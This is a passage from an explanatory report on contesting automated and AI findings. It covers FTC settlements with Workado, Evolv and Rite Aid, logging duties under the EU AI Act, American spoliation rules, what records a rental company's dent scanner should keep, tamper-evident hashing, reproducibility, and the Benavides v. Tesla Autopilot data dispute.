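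Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to also require independent testing. The FTC declined, saying that the ban on unsupported claims was enough. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a requirement that Workado post a statement of the supporting evidence on its website, but the final order doesn't include one. An accused student therefore can't count on finding that evidence online, even though Workado has to keep it for the FTC.

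### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sold schools walk-through scanners that it said would detect weapons and ignore harmless items such as laptops. The FTC sued the company in November 2024, alleging deceptive marketing. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reports from the court filing that a student got a seven-inch knife past a scanner at a New York school in October 2022. A scanner had also missed an off-duty police officer's gun but flagged a lunchbox. After a stabbing, the school made the scanner more sensitive, which doubled the false alarm rate to 50%.

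If that rate means that half of the pupils without weapons set off the alarm, staff at a school of 1,000 would have to check about 500 pupils every morning. Even if the scanner detected every weapon, an armed pupil would be only twice as likely as an unarmed one to set off the alarm, so an alarm would be very weak evidence that a particular pupil was armed.

A federal court approved the FTC's settlement with Evolv on 5 December 2024. Evolv admitted nothing in the settlement. The order, included in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about weapon detection, false alarms or test results without competent and reliable evidence. It doesn't require Evolv to run a new test, but Evolv must keep its advertisements and the complaints it receives about these matters.

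The order also let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded, among others, schools that had first piloted the scanners for at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more. Holyoak (2024), an FTC commissioner, supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel. The remedy helped some customers directly, which is unusual for an order about accuracy claims, but it gave nothing to pupils whom staff had searched because of false alarms.

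### Rite Aid's shoplifting alerts

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters, according to an FTC announcement. The FTC (2023) accused the chain of unfairly harming people by using the system without reasonable care. Staff followed, searched and expelled customers after false matches, and once searched an 11-year-old girl. The case wasn't about advertising, because Rite Aid hadn't told customers it was using the system.

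The complaint says Rite Aid didn't test the software's accuracy or ask its suppliers for test results. One supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. The software gave each match a confidence score, but the alerts to staff generally left it out. Staff were supposed to record what happened after every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they failed to do so for about two-thirds, so Rite Aid couldn't have worked out how often the alerts were wrong.

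The FTC found evidence of errors anyway by comparing the times and places of alerts, which none of the customers who set them off could have done. More than 2,000 alerts followed another alert for the same face in a distant city so quickly that one person was unlikely to have caused both. One picture, uploaded by a shop in the Bronx, produced over 1,000 alerts in about two months, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles.

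The FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation, Decision and Order* banned face recognition in the chain's shops for five years. Rite Aid had to test any other system that analyses customers' bodies or voices for security, both before using it and every year afterwards, in conditions close to actual use. The tests had to check results against outside evidence, such as identity documents, and compare error rates across groups such as race and sex. The company also had to record whether it had judged each output to be wrong and what staff did in response to the output. Its contracts had to require suppliers to provide the information it needed for its risk assessments. If someone complained about an output, Rite Aid had to tell them in writing whether it was wrong and why.

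Workado has to keep evidence about its detector in general, while Rite Aid's order also required a record of each individual output, which is what a wrongly accused shopper needs. But the order also required Rite Aid to delete the photographs and videos from its old system within 45 days unless the law prevented it. Deletion protects tens of thousands of people from further matching, but it could destroy the picture that would clear one of them. A shopper planning to sue would have had to quickly ask the company to preserve it. Rite Aid, which also settled without admitting the allegations, closed its last shops in October 2025, so the testing rules had little chance to produce results.

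Regulators don't always examine accuracy, and the Dutch fine on Uber in August 2026 didn't depend on it.

### Using a regulator's case in a single dispute

The three FTC settlements have limited value as evidence because the complaints contain allegations that none of the companies admitted. Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, and an American court might refuse to treat a settlement as evidence of what happened to anyone else. State consumer laws can help, however. In Massachusetts, a wrongly billed customer can sue under chapter 93A, which directs courts to be guided by how the FTC and federal courts interpret the FTC Act.

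The complaints are most useful for showing what evidence to ask for. A student flagged by Workado's tool could cite the Norwegian developers' test results directly, which avoids any argument about what the settlement proves. The complaints would help little if the flag came from Turnitin, because the case provides no evidence about Turnitin's error rate. Even for Workado, a low accuracy figure would weaken the flag as evidence but would not show that the student wrote the essay.

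Occasionally a regulator's evidence is almost enough to decide one person's case. Suppose Rite Aid had accused a shopper in Los Angeles of being the person in the Bronx picture. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of that picture's alerts, or roughly 30 at most, and called every one a bad match. If more than about 10% of the alerts were right, 30 bad matches in a row would be unlikely, unless staff mainly recorded the bad ones. Together with the alerts' locations, this record would be strong evidence in the shopper's favor.

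| Who decides | Main question | Particular advantage | What stays undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card issuer | Should the charge stay on this account? | The cardholder can withhold payment during the enquiry | Whether the renter owes the company money |
| Arbitrator | Does this person owe the money, or did the employer have just cause? | A binding decision on the facts of one case | How often the system is wrong about other people |
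| Regulator | Did the company have evidence for its claims or take reasonable care? | Access to thousands of findings, and power to demand better testing | Whether a particular finding was right |

These routes also have different timetables. The FTC issued its Rite Aid complaint more than three years after the chain stopped using face recognition. A renter who waited that long for evidence about a scanner would miss the 60-day limit for a card dispute. It makes sense for the renter to send the issuer a letter first, even with only a phone photo, and to ask the rental company for its pickup images at the same time.

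## What an AI system should record and keep

A rental company must keep its pickup images to be able to send them later, and the revised draft of Rule 707 would give companies some reason to do so. Under the explanatory note in Furman's May 2026 report, a judge deciding whether to admit an AI finding would usually look at what the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The note would make a finding with no records behind it harder to use in a federal trial, though it would not require anyone to keep records.

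Before the committee's October meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice asked whether the other side can properly test AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. In that case, the renter's lawyer would have little except the records to test the evidence with.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The most explicit logging duties are in the EU's AI Act, but they cover only "high-risk" systems. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the same minimum applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system, unless other laws, especially data protection law, provide otherwise.

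These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's "digital omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until someone significantly changes its design, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that installs a credit model in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to keep these logs.

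Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The list doesn't include the match score, the match threshold or the software version. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* page notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other high-risk systems should record. An ordinary dent scanner probably isn't a high-risk system, in which case Article 12 wouldn't apply to it.

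### Lost evidence in American courts

American law mostly deals with lost records after the fact. Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep, and in federal civil cases that duty begins when the party should expect a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e), which covers electronic evidence, a judge can act only if the information is lost, the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and further disclosure can't restore or replace it, as the court explained in *Woods v. Scissons* (2021).

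If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge can order whatever is necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the missing images. The judge can tell the jury to presume the images were unfavourable to the party that lost them, or decide the whole case against that party, only if it intended to deprive its opponent of them.

Intent is hard to prove. In a case against the car-parts chain AutoZone, a U.S. District Court found that the company had lost evidence and that the loss had harmed the plaintiff's case. It did not find that the loss was intentional, so only the milder remedies were available. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), an automatic process had deleted relevant evidence. The law firm Sidley reports that the judge let the jury draw a conclusion from the loss if jurors found that BrandTotal had acted intentionally, and ordered the company to pay 75% of what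 Meta had spent raising the matter.

A company can also lose a case by leaving automatic deletion on. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes how AllRide, which a rival was suing, failed to turn off a setting that deleted emails across the company. The judge entered default against it. AllRide had also moved its staff to a messaging app that deleted messages, which made it harder to argue that the loss was accidental.

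All of these rulings concern a duty that begins when a lawsuit is foreseeable. If a rental company routinely deletes pickup images after 30 days and the renter first complains on day 40, Rule 37(e) probably doesn't help the renter. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2016) gave the reason for this limit when it ruled against a car dealer that had discarded its old emails while changing providers. Courts had disagreed about what companies had to keep, and the rule's drafters wanted to reduce the "excessive effort and money" that companies were spending on preservation as a result.

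The constitutional rule for criminal cases is even narrower. Under *California v. Trombetta*, the breath-sample case, a state that destroys evidence violates due process only if the evidence's value to the defence was apparent beforehand and the defendant can't get comparable evidence by other reasonable means. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), if the evidence only might have helped, the defendant must show that the police acted in bad faith. The police in that case had failed to refrigerate clothing that a laboratory could have tested. Youngblood lost, but a DNA test on the same clothing cleared him in 2000.

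Raw machine data will nearly always count as evidence that *might* have helped, because nobody can say what a deleted frame would have shown. Some state courts have rejected *Youngblood* under their own constitutions, but elsewhere a police department that deletes data as routine practice faces little legal risk under that decision.

### A record for one finding

These rules do not specify what a useful record contains. In the hatchback case, the following items would let an outsider check most of the steps between the camera and the $480 bill.

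| Field | What to save | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original input and earlier baseline | Full-size images from Monday and Friday | Is there a dent, and was it there at pickup? |
| Time, device and calibration | Time of each scan, scanner number, last cleaning and calibration | Could someone else have damaged the car, and was the camera working? |
| Model version, settings and threshold | Software version, resizing method, threshold of 0.70 | Which error rates apply to this finding? |
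| Score as well as label | 0.78 for the door, and the lower scores for the reflection and the old scuff | How close was the result, and what else did the model react to? |
| Region or features flagged | Position of the box on the door | What did the software take for a dent? |
| Human review | Reviewer's name, the images they opened, their decision and reason | Did a person really check? |
| Validation report | Test results for that version and threshold | How often is the system wrong about cars like this? |
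| Findings overturned | Earlier bills that the company withdrew, with reasons | Does the system keep making the same mistake? |

The first row matters most. For an AI-writing detector, the equivalent record is the essay exactly as the student submitted it, with any drafts the university holds. For a score, it is each factor's value and source. A Michigan claimant who could see how the state's software had averaged their wages would have understood immediately why it had wrongly flagged them for fraud.

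The flagged region is easy to check when the software reports a dent, because a person can see whether the box surrounds a reflection instead. Credit and fraud models often report a list of "main factors", which a second program may produce by approximating the original model. The list can be useful, but the record should state how the software produced it.

Organisations are likely to record the human review badly. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight when they need a named reviewer with the authority to make the decision. It also helps to record what the reviewer saw first, because an employee who sees a red box marked "dent 0.78" before the photograph isn't giving an independent opinion. In the Sixt disputes over photographs from the wrong day,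 a review log could have shown whether anyone opened the pictures before the bill went out.

The number of overturned findings can establish a minimum error rate, but not the actual rate. Suppose a company sends 300 bills, customers dispute 40, and it cancels 25. If it was right to cancel those 25, at least 8% of the bills were wrong. There may be more errors among the other 275, since some people pay to avoid an argument. The company cancelled 63% of the disputed bills, but that percentage can't be applied to all 300 because customers are more likely to dispute bills that are wrong.

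### What existing standards cover

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations manage AI, organisations should decide when to turn on event logging and have it on at least while the system is in use. ISO/IEC 24970, which circulated as a draft in 2025, deals specifically with AI system logging. It sets general requirements and a common way of describing logged events, which can make logs easier to read. But because it is meant for systems as different as chatbots and factory robots, it is unlikely to settle how long to keep records for a particular use, such as a rental company's photos of its cars.

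appliedAI Institute links Article 12 to common engineering practices, such as giving each dataset and each training run a unique identifier. These would help a developer find out why a model went wrong. A renter would also need something that connects those identifiers to one bill.

Two older sets of rules come closer to requiring the records needed when a finding is disputed. The FTC's order against Rite Aid required the company to record each output and whether it had judged that output to be wrong. American rules for event data recorders, the crash recorders in cars, list the measurements to store, such as speed and braking in the seconds before an impact. They also require manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available. Without that requirement, the manufacturer could be the only party able to read the evidence.

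### Showing that nobody changed the file

A company that keeps the right images may still have to show that they are the ones the scanner took. Four steps, in this order, make tampering much easier to detect.

1. Software computes a hash of each image, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash. For SHA-256, a common method, nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.
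2. The camera signs the hash at the moment of capture, using a secret key stored inside it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that camera's key and fits that file.
3. An independent service adds a trusted timestamp by signing the hash together with the time. The service never needs to see the picture.
4. From then on, an access log records everyone who opens, copies or deletes the file. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so removing a line breaks the chain. The company should regularly lodge the latest hash with an outsider, or it could rewrite the whole log.

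The order matters because each step covers a weakness in an earlier one. A hash stored beside the image gives little protection, since anyone who can replace the picture can replace the hash too. A timestamp proves the file existed by a certain time, but not that the camera took the picture then. An access log of this kind would have been useful in the Horizon cases, where Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. Signatures also become less secure over time, so a company that keeps files for many years should add a fresh timestamp before the old method becomes weak.

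Emailing the images taken at pickup to the renter before the car leaves the lot provides much of the protection against altered images that cryptography would. If the company later produces different images, the renter has the originals.

These methods can't show that anyone read the picture correctly. If someone misreads a lamp's reflection in a photograph, a signature doesn't correct the error and may make a claims handler more confident in the wrong conclusion. A camera can also sign a genuine photograph of a fake picture on a screen. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its image-signing service after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras sign a picture the camera had not taken. Signed originals might have exposed the altered table photographs in the Airbnb dispute, but they would not have helped a renter when the scuff was real but predated pickup.

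A failed hash check does not by itself prove that someone tampered with a photograph. A messaging app that compresses the photograph changes its hash without changing anything a viewer would notice. The renter's phone photo from Friday could fail the check because a relative forwarded it through such an app.

### Why a second run can give a different answer

An expert who receives the image may want to rerun the scanner's software to see whether the door still scores 0.78. The score may change even if nobody has done anything wrong.

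The most common reason is an update. The supplier may have retrained the model since Monday, and if the software runs on the supplier's servers, the old version may no longer be available to anyone. Changes to the software around the model also matter. If a new image library shrinks the photograph to 640 by 640 pixels using a slightly different method, the six-pixel dent that reaches the model will also change slightly.

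Chatbots are usually designed to pick each word at random from the probable ones, which may be why Copilot gave a New York judge three different answers to one investment question. To reproduce a chatbot's answer, an expert would need the full prompt, the hidden instructions that came with it, the sampling settings and, if the supplier allows it, the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices.

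Even a program with no random step can give different results from the same input, because computers round numbers. In one common number format, 100,000,000 plus 1 is still 100,000,000, since the format has no room for the extra digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves zero. If the computer subtracts first and then adds the 1, the answer is 1. Graphics chips split a calculation into many parts and may add them up in a different order each time.

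These rounding differences are usually tiny. They could move a score from 0.7001 to 0.6999 and turn a finding into no finding, but they would be very unlikely to move the hatchback's 0.78 below 0.70. If a rerun gives 0.62 for the same picture, something more than rounding has changed.

To be able to rerun an analysis exactly, a company should save the original image file, the model's weights, the code that prepares the image, the settings and threshold, the versions of the supporting software and the type of chip. Most of this is the same for every car, so the company can store one copy per software version and record that version's hash with each finding. If a supplier holds the model, the contract should require the supplier to keep old versions for as long as customers can dispute findings. An expert who still can't get an exact match could run the image 20 times and report the range of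 results.

A successful rerun shows only that the software really did produce the finding, not that the finding is right.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for his phone, according to Insurance Journal (2026). He said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

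Right after a fatal Tesla crash, the car's Autopilot computer packed its data into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sent it to the company. Tesla can turn a snapshot into an "augmented" video of what the car detected and what it planned to do. Thadani and Siddiqui write in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a reprinted Washington Post report, that Tesla's server confirmed receipt and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

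Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and in May 2023 began asking for the data. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes Tesla's response. The company found video from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it had never received the complete snapshot. It had searched its servers for the identification numbers of the Autopilot computer and the trip without finding the snapshot. In May 2024, Tesla told the court it had no log data beyond what it had already produced.

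The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. About two months after the crash, a police investigator had taken them to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data onto a thumb drive and told him it was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence inconsistent with it. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that switching on the computer could start software updates and put the data snapshot at risk.

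In 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers from the police and brought in a hacker known online as greentheonly. He worked from a forensic copy, which left the original untouched. Within minutes he found the snapshot data, which had been marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it just after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. That is hard to reconcile with testimony from one of its engineers that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Tesla's lawyer told the Post that the company had been "clumsy" but had not hidden anything.

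The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. Courts ordinarily reserve such penalties for wilful or bad-faith violations. She found insufficient evidence of intent and ordered Tesla to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving the data. Because they had recovered it, Tesla could also argue that they had lost nothing. Rule 37(e) would have been a poor fit for the same reason, since it covers only evidence that cannot be restored.

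The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine* records that two claims, defective design and failure to warn, would go to trial in July 2025. Jurors watched a video, made from the recovered data, that showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and then a pedestrian about 116 feet away, while planning a path straight through them. If the car was still doing 62 mph, it was 1.9 seconds from the parked vehicle and 1.3 seconds from the pedestrian when it detected each. The plaintiffs had told the judge that log data would show the radar picking up the parked vehicle from more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds, away.

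Tesla's lawyer argued that the video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that it showed a car that failed to warn its driver. The recording established much of what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide who was to blame.

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that $43 million of this was compensation and $200 million was punitive damages, and that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla asked for a new trial, arguing that evidence suggesting it had hidden or lost data was irrelevant and had "led the jury astray". An unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking told the Post that the dispute over the data had probably affected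 the verdict significantly. That is plausible, but the jury heard plenty of other evidence, including Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists an appeal to the Eleventh Circuit as pending. In July the Chamber and its allies filed a brief urging that court to throw out the verdict.

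A Florida judge was harsher in a separate case. Tesla had produced thousands of pages but none of the records, known as TIRs, that the court had ordered it to disclose. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Tesla handed over 123,000 pages of TIRs and related material in July 2025. It also reports that the judge found in October that Tesla had deliberately disregarded his orders. According to Electrek, he called Tesla's claim that it couldn't find the records "not credible". A Tesla witness had testified that staff could find them by clicking on links.

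By its own account, Tesla had kept the crucial record in *Benavides* but failed to find it for more than a year. Companies therefore need to be able to find their records as well as keep them. IAPP similarly says that ordinary companies often have retention policies but can't prove that anyone knows how to retrieve a particular AI system's logs. A rental company could test this every month by picking ten old bills at random and trying to assemble the full record for each from the customer's name and rental date.

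The case also shows the value of a copy outside the company's control. The plaintiffs had one only because the police had kept a metal box for five years. The hacker says Tesla has since tightened access and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. Such controls may protect owners from thieves, but unless the company has to supply a readable copy, owners must rely on the company's own search.

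### Privacy, cost and lawsuits

However, the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and a scan may show a number plate, a face or a child's seat in the back. Organisations can still keep what they need for legal claims. People can also require an organisation to keep data about them that it would otherwise delete, if they need the data for a claim of their own. A renter in Europe could use that right to have Friday's images kept.

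The objection to keeping records is much stronger for face recognition. A shop that stored every visitor's face in case somebody later disputed a match would harm far more people than it helped. It could instead keep the picture, match score and candidate list for anyone its staff stop, and delete the faces that matched nobody. It could measure its error rates by testing the system on volunteers.

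Storing the images need not cost much. Suppose a scan produces 20 images of 5 MB each, or 100 MB. At two scans per rental and 100,000 rentals a year, a company would collect 20 TB a year. If it deleted images after six months, it would hold about 10 TB at a time. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, storage would cost $3,000 a year, or three cents per rental.

UVeye advertises 1,000 images per scan. At the same 5 MB each, the yearly total would be about 1,000 TB and the cost would be $1.50 per rental. A company might reasonably want to reduce that cost by keeping only the flagged cars' images for longer. In the earlier example, the scanner flagged 2,880 of 100,000 cars, so their images would take up about 29 TB, or 0.6 TB with the smaller scans. Heavier compression would also save space, but it can blur the fine detail that distinguishes a dent from a reflection. Storage will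 probably cost less than the staff time needed to answer requests.

Companies also worry that their records will help the people suing them. A list of overturned findings could show that a rental company knew its scanner misread wet paint and kept billing customers. That risk is real, but the same records would let the company prove its valid charges and fix the scanner before it led to more false ones.

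But not every company will keep its records out of self-interest. A company that charges the card first and never expects to sue may lose very little by deleting its pickup images early. Decision-makers can change that by refusing to accept a finding of "new damage" when the company could easily have kept those images and didn't. The American rule on unverifiable credit records and the Saarland speed-camera ruling already work similarly.

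### How long to keep it

A company should base its retention period on how long people have to object. In an American card dispute, the first statement may take up to a month to arrive, the customer then has 60 days to object, and the issuer has 90 days to respond. That adds up to about six months, so a company should keep every scan for at least that long after the last bill that could depend on it. The scan of one renter's return may also be the baseline for the next renter, so deleting it when the first rental closes could leave the second renter with no defence.

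The period should run from the day the person learns of the finding. Some Michigan claimants learned of a fraud finding only when the state took their wages, and a six-month period that began when the software made the finding could have ended by then.

When a company sends a bill, it should set aside the full record for that car and keep it until the company cancels the bill or the time to sue has passed, which for a contract claim is often several years. Only a few per cent of scans would need this treatment.

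A renter's objection, even a plain email saying "that dent was already there", should trigger a hold that stops anyone from deleting relevant records until the dispute ends. The hold should cover both scans, the software version, the review log and the scanner's other findings that day, on the supplier's servers as well as the company's. Software should apply the hold automatically, because an employee can forget to switch off a deletion setting. The company should then tell the renter what it has saved.

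A rental company can't keep a hatchback off the road for months over a $300 repair, so a hold can't preserve the dented door for long. Before the work starts, the body shop can photograph the dent from several angles with a ruler beside it, and the company can give the renter a few days to inspect it.
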